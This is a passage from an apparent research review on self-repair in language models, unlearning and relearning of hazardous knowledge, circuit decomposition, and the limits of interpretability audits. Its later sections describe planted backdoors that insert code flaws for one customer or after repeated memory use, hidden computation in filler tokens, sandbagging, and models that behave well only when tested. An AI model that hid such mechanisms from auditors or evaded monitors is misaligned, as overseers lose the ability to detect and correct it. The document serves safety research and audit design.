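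McKenzie and colleagues tested what caused the restarts by giving an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic openings that the steered one had written. The unsteered copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and no component has to detect the steering.

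Seeing relevant text accounts for roughly half of the improvement in what the steered model wrote after correcting itself. The team scored the relevance of the model's writing in 447 cases. The average score was 8.7 without any helpful opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening as long as the model's own correction, and 54.5 after a real correction. The rest of the improvement could come from the particular wording of the correction or from other mechanisms inside the model.

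McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 features associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random features of similar activity did not reduce successful recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but about three quarters of the restarts remained without them. Other features could have compensated, or the original list could have been incomplete, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

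None of this is direct evidence about removal, because steering adds a signal instead of taking a component away. McKenzie and colleagues contrast their finding with the silent compensation of the Hydra effect. The finding does reveal a weakness in how researchers usually test removals, though, because most experiments on self-repair measure the score of one token. A model that fails to produce a behaviour immediately might still produce it a few paragraphs later, since each token it writes becomes input for the ones that follow. An auditor can check for this by letting the altered model write answers as long as those users would see.

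### Whether unlearned knowledge returns after training

Unlearning changes a model's weights to remove specific knowledge or a behaviour. Researchers often test it on WMDP, multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They then train the model a little more and measure how much of what was removed returns.

In most of these tests, much of the unwanted behaviour survives. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares three unlearning methods on a 7-billion-parameter model and reports that nearly all performance on the biology questions returned after 200 training steps. Behaviour can also return suddenly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), retraining on ten examples of an unlearned deceptive behaviour brought it back on only 2.2% and 3.3% of new tests in two runs.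 Anyone who stopped testing there would have thought the removal was robust, but after 25 examples the rate was 88.3%.

Recovery also depends on the training data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on a few relevant examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, while training on irrelevant ones did not. However, *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports some recovery even after training on ordinary instructions that didn't contain the forgotten material. The paper adds a second stage to existing unlearning methods. This stage reduced accidental recovery and made deliberate recovery harder, but prevented neither.

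Relearning is limited evidence about self-repair, because a model that had lost some knowledge could learn it again, just as it did the first time. To show that the knowledge was never gone, researchers need to find that the model relearns faster than one that never had it, or that it recovers facts missing from the new training data.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the latter sort. They taught models the personal details of invented people, applied unlearning to some of those details, and then trained the models on details of different people. Many of the forgotten details came back even though they were not in the new data, so at least some of the information must have remained in the weights. The main results concern email addresses, the easiest details to guess from a name, so a few apparent recoveries could be lucky guesses.

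*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that knowledge returns because existing unlearning methods mostly change a model's activations along the directions in which they vary most, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes along directions with less variation are harder to undo, and a method that targets those directions reduced recovery on the biology and cybersecurity questions. On this account, the original mechanism is still largely intact, so the knowledge can return without a backup taking over.

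Some apparent successes at unlearning are also misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Several recovered little of the forgotten knowledge, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. Versions with a larger change to the circuit for that knowledge tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65), possibly because models that had forgotten nothing had nothing to recover. Either way, a large change to a circuit doesn't show that the unlearning will last.

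### Whether finding the circuit first makes a removal last longer

If unlearning fails because it leaves the original mechanism in place, locating that mechanism first should help. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) tested LOCUS, a method that uses activation patching to find the modules that matter for answering hazardous questions, then changes only a small set of weights within them.

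The knowledge was concentrated in some modules but not confined to them. Depending on the model, the top 20% of modules accounted for 47% to 58% of the measured causal effect. In Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on the WMDP questions from 62.1% to 38.9% while keeping 95.8% of the model's general performance. A method that changed weights throughout the model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Guessing would score 25%, so neither method removed all the knowledge.

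When Das and Roy retrained models that started from about 40% accuracy, all recovered, though LOCUS models generally recovered more slowly. Das and Roy describe the recovery as delayed rather than prevented. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of locating the knowledge, because LOCUS also avoids changes that would harm other skills and uses additional training to suppress alternative routes.

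The experiment by Boglioni and colleagues separates these factors better, because they controlled where the model stored each person's details by letting training on those details update only certain randomly chosen weights. They then scored how accurately each unlearning method targeted those weights, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect targeting. No existing method did much better than chance. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515, and it does not try to locate the knowledge.

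The two methods that do look for a location first, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, were worse than SimNPO at keeping the email addresses forgotten, and many came back after further training. A simple method that Boglioni and colleagues supplied with the true locations scored 0.915 for targeting and resisted best. But it was no better than SimNPO for numerical details such as phone numbers, and nobody would have the true locations outside an experiment. Accurate knowledge of the mechanism can therefore make a removal more durable, but relying on a wrong location may be worse than not using one at all.

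Circuits might also change during unlearning. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that training greatly changed the circuits for skills that depend mainly on attention, such as induction. A circuit located before such changes is a poor guide to later updates. When a circuit changes little, locating it first can seem to work well, which the paper calls an "illusion of effectiveness". *CLUE* (2025) reports better forgetting than other localization methods when it uses circuits to choose which neurons to change, but notes that its circuits are static and don't reflect changes during unlearning.

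Circuit analysis may be more useful for predicting which removals will be difficult. Cheng (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found that examples easy to unlearn used short pathways in the early and middle parts of the model, while hard ones used longer pathways that extended closer to the output. A developer could use this finding to decide where to test most thoroughly, though it doesn't show how long a removal would last.

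### How strongly the evidence bears on a removal claim

For a claim about a model with fixed weights, the TopKLoRA experiment is the strongest evidence, because it tested the altered model on thousands of prompts and allowed later layers to respond. It supports removal claims about planted, sparse mechanisms with known triggers. The dormant refusal features are the strongest contrary evidence, especially in Gemma. They show that disabling everything active in the intact model may not be enough, but a developer who tests the altered model directly would discover this. The four failed ablations provide little evidence either way, and the steering results are mainly a reason to test long answers.

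Relearning matters most when other people can change the weights. If anyone can download a model, a removal that 25 examples can reverse provides little protection. A developer who keeps control of the weights can repeat the removal. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* found that reapplying the same unlearning update after retraining still reduced performance on the biology questions, even in models retrained on the forgotten material. The developer would still have to repeat the removal tests after every round of training, including training unrelated to the behaviour.

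Redundancy can also protect safeguards, so developers have a reason not to eliminate it everywhere. An attacker who wanted to disable refusal in Gemma would have had to overcome the features that kept the model refusing after it lost others. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar point about resistance to steering, which could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations but could also interfere with a developer who steers the model to make it safer. Training a model to have fewer backups might make both dangerous behaviours and refusal easier to remove.

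## Whether a model can be divided into parts that stay valid under any ablation

Most research on self-repair takes attention heads, neurons or features as given, ablates them, and then tries to correct for how the rest of the model responds. The alternative is to divide the model into parts that require less correction. An explanation then lists the parts the model uses on an input, and is valid only if removing any combination of the other parts leaves the output unchanged.

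This rule also detects parts that cancel each other. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example built on XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One part passes on the input *x*₂ and two others each pass on *x*₁. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, so the output is *x*₂. Removing one copy changes the output, but removing both does not. A researcher who removed the pair together might call both parts unused. The stricter rule counts them as used because removing just one changes the output.

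### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply the rule to a model's weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, rewrites each weight matrix *W* as a sum:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each term is a subcomponent, which reads from one direction in activation space (*v*) and writes to another (*u*). A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, because networks seem to pack more computations into a matrix than it has dimensions. The remainder, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

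The terms must add up to the model's own weights, so this method has less freedom than a transcoder to reproduce the model's output through a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model, cross-layer transcoders can turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of single-step ones.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

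mask = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

Here *g* is the estimated importance and *r* is any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the mask is 1 and the subcomponent stays. If *g* is 0, the mask equals *r*, so the subcomponent can be fully present, partly present or absent.

Training pushes the importances down while penalizing any change that the masks cause in the model's output. It chooses *r* both at random and with an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts *r* to change the output as much as possible. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with only random choices of *r*, an adversary could afterwards find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

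### How well the parts reproduce a small language model

The team decomposed a four-layer model trained on part of The Pile. The model has 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. They split its 24 weight matrices (not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back) into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 had a measurable role. On average, 205 of these 9,972 (about 2%) were important at each position.

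The table shows how well the model predicts new text with different parts in place, measured by loss (lower is better). The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts in place | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
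| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right next token by about a fifth. That is a fairly good result for 205 parts per position, but a model with an eighth of the training performs as well. Adding random amounts of the supposedly unimportant parts improves the predictions, so those parts must contribute to them.

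The adversary did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two match. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so an adversary can still ruin the output by removing only parts that the method labels unimportant.

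In one of the team's case studies, the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". The researchers found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that predicts the bracket when all the others are removed. It failed completely when an adversary could put some of the other subcomponents back. For the shorter text "< u", a circuit they selected with an adversary had 162 subcomponents. A very small circuit may therefore work only because the researcher has removed everything that would interfere with it.

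The case study also includes a small test of backup. Ablating one of two important subcomponents lowered the probability of the bracket to 0.158, ablating the other lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.19 before rounding, close to the joint loss of 3.22. So on this prompt neither subcomponent makes up for the loss of the other, whereas in GPT-2 small the backup name movers do make up for the loss of the name movers.

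Parameter decomposition may also change what counts as a backup. In the attention layer the team studied most closely, every query and key subcomponent (the parts that determine where heads attend) was spread over several heads. If GPT-2 small is similar, some cases of one head covering for another could be a single computation spread across heads.

### Too little robustness and too much

Bushnaq and colleagues do not want their decomposition to withstand every possible adversary, and they give a reason for each side of the problem.

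With too little robustness, explanations of different inputs can't be combined. In an extreme case, a decomposition could have a separate component for every text in the training data, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. Every explanation would then have one component and a perfect score, but the decomposition would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. The adversary rules this out by switching on components that belong to other texts, which ruins the output. A decomposition that passes this test can support claims about several texts at once, because the components that explain one text and those that explain another should together still give the right output on both.

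If the test requires too much robustness, it would reject explanations that most researchers would accept. The team's toy case is a network that holds more circuits than it has neurons and uses only a few of them on any input. Each unused circuit adds a little noise to the output. Suppose the right answer leads by a margin of 1, and 400 unused circuits each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Most of this noise cancels, leaving a typical total of 0.01 × √400 = 0.2, so the model still gets the answer right. If an adversary removes the 200 or so circuits that happen to help, the remaining 200 subtract 2 in total, and the margin falls to −1. The model then gives the wrong answer, even though the circuit that calculates the right one is intact.

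An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related difficulty with "interference weights". Two components that never interact on real text can still be strongly connected in the weights, only because they share a crowded residual stream. If researchers could identify these connections accurately, they might be able to delete them and study the remaining circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues deal with the noise by restricting the adversary. In evaluation, it must keep each subcomponent's *r* the same across a batch of 128 texts. Noise differs from text to text, so values that exploit it on one text will usually fail on the others, while a real flaw in the decomposition should show up on many. In training, the adversary starts each batch with the values from the previous one and adjusts them only three times.

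The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations people are likely to perform. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, is unlikely to ablate the exact combination of parts that amplifies the noise on some unrelated input, and if they did, the model would do worse only on that input. This argument is reasonable for ordinary editing but less reassuring for a safety case about a single catastrophic input, or about an attacker who can search for the worst combination.

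### Where backups fit in

The rule keeps an explanation valid when someone removes parts that the model isn't using. Self-repair happens when someone removes a part that the model is using, and the method doesn't guarantee that the explanation stays valid in that case.

In the earlier network, components A and B are duplicates, and removing both would change the output, so the method has to mark at least one of them as important. If A is marked as important and protected from ablation, ablating B has no effect. Because the method also tries to keep importances low, it tends to leave B out. A backup that is idle while A works would get an importance of zero for the same reason. Its weights would still be in the sum, but nothing would identify them as a backup.

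A developer who wanted to disable A would therefore have to remove it and estimate the importances again in the altered model, where B should now stand out. Conditional co-ablation makes the same comparison between heads. Parameter decomposition might supply better parts to compare, but the developer would still have to compare them.

### Transformers with very few connections

Another option is to train a model that is easier to divide into parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code this way at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that the model can't easily spread a concept over many parts.

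The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it mean-ablated. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

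The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

To test whether the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model running. This severely impaired performance. The result is useful evidence about self-repair because an effective backup would have kept the model working, but it covers only mean ablation and simple tasks.

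Sparse training did not eliminate redundancy. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, one attention layer largely repeated the work of the layer before it. The researchers removed the second layer from their description and scaled up the first to compensate. They checked that this simplification was fair, and it probably is for explaining how the model counts, but an auditor would want the list of the circuit's parts to include the duplicate layer.

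Their account of the bracket circuit also led to a correct prediction. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, both in the complete sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of the standards of causal scrubbing. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But Drori also found that the shortfall matters, because the search for circuits could return ones that the model wasn't using.

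In the clearest example, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the correct words, needed about 10 nodes.

A second test used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun matched the first name. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the target. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on sentences where both people had the same gender, as expected if they picked the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model must have used a different method, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences.

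Part of the problem was the final rescaling step, which magnifies what is left after an ablation, as it does in self-repair. Freezing the scaling factors led to much larger circuits. Drori had mostly used zero ablation and thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though with larger circuits, of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that complete ablation lets a search pick parts whose removal happens to cancel out, and recommended removing random or adversarial subsets instead. Drori criticizes the search but leaves open whether sparse training is promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for sparse training, finding that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the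 ordinary model Pythia-70M.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

They propose getting around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and made the ordinary model much more likely to close a string with the other mark. They suggest doing the same for a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception or refusal, to provide evidence for a safety case. An auditor would then have to show that the bridge hadn't left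 out a mechanism in the ordinary model.

### Proving a bound from an explanation

All these tests sample from the possible inputs and ablations, but a mathematical proof can cover every case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

Each of 151 models was trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The explanation is that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the one just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

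There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so one can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. That soon becomes impossible for larger models, so Gross and colleagues used the explanation to shorten the proof. Where the explanation didn't cover the contribution of a part of the model, they assumed the worst value that part could take, which they call pessimal ablation. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

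| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's three pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how they work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A rough approximation of the direct pathway | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The direct pathway in the last row runs from the final number to the output, bypassing the attention head. It contributes almost nothing to the answer, but when the proof only loosely limits how much it could contribute, the proof can guarantee almost nothing about the model.

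Small unexplained errors can also make a guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix in the attention calculation with a simple approximation, which introduced a small error each time. These errors largely failed to build up in the real model, but the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination, so its limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. The toy case of Bushnaq and colleagues has the same difficulty, because noise that cancels in practice need not cancel in the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, and suggest settling for arguments about typical cases.

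For safety, proofs have an advantage over a circuit diagram because they bound what the whole model does, so nobody has to list its backup components. The calculation is also valid for any weights of the same form, so a developer who removed a component could run it again on the altered model and get a new guarantee, though it might be weak.

These proofs concern average accuracy, however. A model guaranteed to be 95.3% accurate could still give wrong answers on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs. A developer with a similar guarantee about a dangerous behaviour would not know whether the behaviour could occur on the few prompts that matter. The developer would also need a mathematical definition of the behaviour, which is easy to write for "the largest of four numbers" and very hard for "deception".

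### Circuits that hold over a continuous range

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves something closer to the rule at the start of this section. It uses neural network verification software and seeks two guarantees. The first is that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full model's for every input in a small region around chosen examples. The second is that the output stays within that distance whatever values the rest of the network takes, as long as some input in the region could produce them.

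The second guarantee covers infinitely many replacement values in one calculation. In tests on four small image classifiers, 38% to 58% of the circuits found by ordinary searches with zero ablation met this standard, depending on the classifier. With mean ablation, the range was 33% to 63%. All the circuits from the new method met it and were about the same size as the ordinary ones. But the new method took about 90 minutes to find a circuit in the classifier of everyday objects, while the ordinary search took a fraction of a second.

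Under certain conditions, the two guarantees together mean that adding parts to a valid circuit can never make it invalid. Bushnaq and colleagues want their decomposition to have a similar property, but they only optimize for it, whereas here it follows from a proof.

The same property makes it easier to show that a group of parts is indispensable. If the rest of the network can't guarantee the right output while the group's values vary, no smaller circuit that leaves the group out can do so either. One check therefore rules out a vast number of circuits. But "indispensable" here means only that some change to the group would move the output too far. The network might still behave the same way after other changes, including complete removal of the group, so the check doesn't prove that the network has no backup.

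### How much of this could carry over to large models

In small networks, researchers can test a part without trying it alongside every combination of the others, which pessimists argue would take too long. A verifier can cover a continuous range of replacement values at once, and an adversary can search for the worst combination instead of listing them all. Developers can also use sparse training to influence how separable a model's parts are, as TopKLoRA did for a planted backdoor. These results are evidence against the claim that neural networks can't have dependable parts.

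These results are much weaker evidence that a developer could certify a frontier model. The strict proofs concern a one-layer transformer and small image classifiers. The largest model here that anyone has fully decomposed has 67 million parameters, and its decomposition fails against a strong adversary. More computing power would help with speed, but it would not explain why noise cancels. Without that explanation, the guarantees weaken as calculations get longer.

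GPT-2 small would be a good next test because it is only about twice the size of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and its backup heads are well documented. If a decomposition put the name movers and their backups into shared subcomponents, removing those subcomponents should end the behaviour with little repair. If it kept them separate, researchers could remove the name movers' subcomponents, recalculate the importances, and check whether the known backups ranked highest.

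## Whether a safety audit could miss hidden computation

An auditor can also run the intact model on a set of prompts, read its activations, and look for signs of something dangerous. Like an attribution graph, this kind of audit removes nothing from the model, so it doesn't trigger self-repair.

A mechanism that changes a model's output on a prompt must run on that prompt and change activations that an auditor could record. An audit that reads activations can therefore miss a dangerous mechanism only if the mechanism never runs on the inputs the auditors try, or if the auditors record its activations without recognising what they mean.

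### Two redundant paths under three kinds of audit

Suppose a coding assistant inserts security flaws into the code it writes, and either of two internal paths, A and B, is enough to produce a flaw. Path A runs on every prompt in the auditors' test set. The table compares three designs for path B. In the last design, B runs only when the prompt names a particular customer, and no test prompt does. For the reading audit, we assume auditors would recognise either path if it were active.

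| Audit | B always runs | B runs only if A is disabled | B runs only for one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read activations | Finds A and B | Finds A | Finds A |
| Ablate one path at a time | Finds neither | Finds neither | Finds A |
| Also ablate both together | Finds A and B | Finds A and B | Finds A |

The single-ablation audit fails in the first two designs because the paths are redundant, so the flaws persist whichever one the auditor removes. The reading audit misses B when B is idle, but it still finds A, which is enough to stop the release. Missing B would cause harm only if the developer then disabled A and released the model without auditing it again.

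In the last design, every audit misses B. The developer could disable A, see the flaws disappear from all the test prompts, and release a model that still inserts them for one customer. This is the most dangerous mistake in the table, and it is not caused by self-repair.

An idle path can also be dangerous when the active one is harmless. If a harmless mechanism suppresses a harmful one, a reading audit will correctly find nothing wrong with the model's current behaviour, but later training or ablation could release the harmful one. Attribution graphs also miss inactive features.

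### Mechanisms that act only on unfamiliar inputs

Real networks can contain something like the path for one customer. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly, because every training string satisfied both or neither. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires the parentheses to nest properly. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings that also satisfied both rules or neither.

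The team then tested the models on strings where the rules disagree, such as "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but doesn't nest. Many models applied one of the two rules consistently, but a small group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These models can't have relied on that shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have been right on only 75% of them.

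Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut came from a circuit that the models needed early in training and later learned to suppress, but only on familiar strings. The shortcut appeared only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a technique that shrinks weights a model doesn't need. An auditor could not have detected it from the models' answers on familiar strings, no matter how many they tried.

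The same study included an ablation test that bears more directly on self-repair, in which every attention head was forced to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on unfamiliar strings changed substantially. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, so the effect on familiar strings was a poor predictor of the effect on unfamiliar ones.

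Li and colleagues propose that models may contain many backup circuits that compensate for an ablation on familiar data but are unreliable on unfamiliar data. If so, self-repair could make a component look unimportant in testing even though the model depends on it in unusual cases.

They didn't observe a backup taking over, though, and the result has a simpler explanation. Checking nesting and counting parentheses both give the right answer on familiar strings, so a model that could no longer check nesting could still answer correctly by counting. Counting is easy even after the ablation, because a head that attends evenly to everything still picks up the proportion of opening and closing parentheses. The ablation also affected every head at once, so no head could have compensated with an attention pattern of its own. Under either explanation, an auditor who tests an ablation only on familiar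 inputs learns little about its effect on unfamiliar ones.

Reading activations worked better. Some heads attended differently to positions where the nesting was wrong. If a model had heads that did this on familiar strings, it usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, so its activations helped to predict its behaviour on new inputs.

But the heads were not always the cause of that behaviour. Ablating attention in models with the most common type of these heads made the models follow the nesting rule more closely. A quarter of the heads of this type also attended to different positions on unfamiliar strings. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would use, but ablating the heads with that pattern left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

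An auditor could therefore get a useful warning from activations without finding the mechanism, but the warning would be hard to calibrate. Li and colleagues could learn which patterns went with which rule because they had hundreds of models and knew how each one behaved on the unfamiliar inputs. The auditor of a frontier model has only one model and doesn't know how it will behave on such inputs.

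### Dangerous features that rarely activate

In 2024, Anthropic published a sketch of a safety case that relied mainly on reading activations. The developer would use a sparse dictionary to find "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and watch for them while people used the model. If the features activated more than a handful of times, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. Self-repair wouldn't directly undermine this approach, because the developer would be monitoring the intact model.

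But the developer would have to know which features to watch. One reader objected that a dictionary generally learns only features that are active somewhere in its training data, whereas the most concerning features should almost never be active in a model that behaves well. Developers could look for these features in a version of the model from before its safety training, or by running the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. They could also prompt or steer the model to misbehave. In each case, they would have to assume that the same features activate when the model misbehaves on its own. Steering also brings back the problems of intervention.

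Anthropic accepted in its reply that finding these features was an open problem. If no single feature is a clear enough sign, auditors would need a rule that combines several. For example, they might raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and no feature marks the thought as a fictional character's. The sketch came with a warning that it didn't fully address the risk of sabotage.

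Reading activations is easier when auditors already know where to look. Anthropic studied early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, and found that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active when the model took reckless actions during tasks. But the auditors had picked out these episodes because of what the model did, so the finding doesn't show that they would have found the episodes from the features alone.

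Auditors also read the text a model writes while it works through a problem, but this text reveals much less than the activations do. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model probably benefits a little from filler, such as "1 2 3", in place of written reasoning. The filler contains nothing about the problem, so any benefit must come from computation in the activations while the model processes the filler.

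Anthropic considers computation during filler a much smaller risk than full reasoning hidden in a model's text, because computation during filler can't build up through many successive steps. When Anthropic replaced the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase, the model solved mathematics problems just as well, which suggests that it wasn't hiding information in the wording. But Anthropic hasn't tested most of the dangerous tasks a model might do without writing out its reasoning. It says that some, such as subtly underperforming on purpose, may not require much reasoning.

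### Audits of models with planted faults

Giving auditors a model with a known fault is one way to estimate what an audit misses. Anthropic has done this several times, and the table summarises the results it describes in the Mythos Preview report.

| Model under audit | Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Subtle misalignment from fine-tuning, made hard to discover | Human investigators identified the behaviour and its cause |
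| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten odd behaviours, each produced by hidden instructions | An automated auditor identified seven |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misalignment from realistic training | The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attempts to undermine Anthropic, with no training to hide them | A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and cleared two harmless models |
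| Model in the latest exercise | Flaws in code, but only after repeated use of one memory file | The audit missed it |

The Haiku exercise, which Marks and colleagues described in 2025, is the most informative about tools. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse dictionaries, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts. Access to the model's internals probably helped, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their success came from interpretability.

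Anthropic doesn't mention planting a backup mechanism in any of the models used in these exercises. A backup would have made little difference, because the auditors only had to recognise a fault in a working model. To test for self-repair, an exercise would need a second stage in which the auditors try to disable the fault. The organisers could plant the same fault through two mechanisms, with one idle while the other works, and not tell the auditors what triggers it. They would then test the altered model on triggers the auditors hadn't seen. The researchers who removed backdoors with TopKLoRA came close to this second stage, but they knew the trigger and didn't plant a backup.

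The model that escaped detection behaved much like the assistant with a hidden path for one customer. Anthropic had trained it to introduce bugs only after it had worked in several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic hadn't trained it to conceal this behavior in other situations, but the audit never created the conditions that triggered it.

In the same report, Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. In a coherently misaligned model, the computations behind the bad aims influence most of what it does, even if its behaviour usually looks normal. In a model with context-dependent misalignment, those computations run only in certain situations, and the model may be entirely safe otherwise. Anthropic says its audits provide better evidence against coherent misalignment, and that it relies more on monitoring and trial use by its own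 staff for the context-dependent kind.

If a harmful computation runs on one prompt in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers it. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the computation when it ran. If a model is coherently misaligned, a few prompts might be enough to trigger the computation, and the main difficulty would be recognising it.

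### How much weight risk reports give to circuits

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Developers could use circuit evidence to claim that they have removed a dangerous ability, which would support an argument from inability, or that a model contains no mechanism for deception, which would support an argument from trustworthiness.

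Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out a full argument about misalignment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged that risk to be very low but not completely negligible.

This conclusion relied very little on circuit analysis. Anthropic (2025) says in the main report that it did not use interpretability tools "in any significant way". It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Its evidence came from tests of the model's abilities, many kinds of behavioural test, experience with earlier models, and monitoring. It considered no single monitoring measure strong, but thought that together they would probably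 reveal a model that often attempted sabotage.

Anthropic expected to need interpretability more in future, because a more capable model might recognise tests and behave well only during them. The company hoped that evidence from inside the model would be harder for the model to manipulate. It also said it would have wanted more of this evidence if it hadn't already released similar models.

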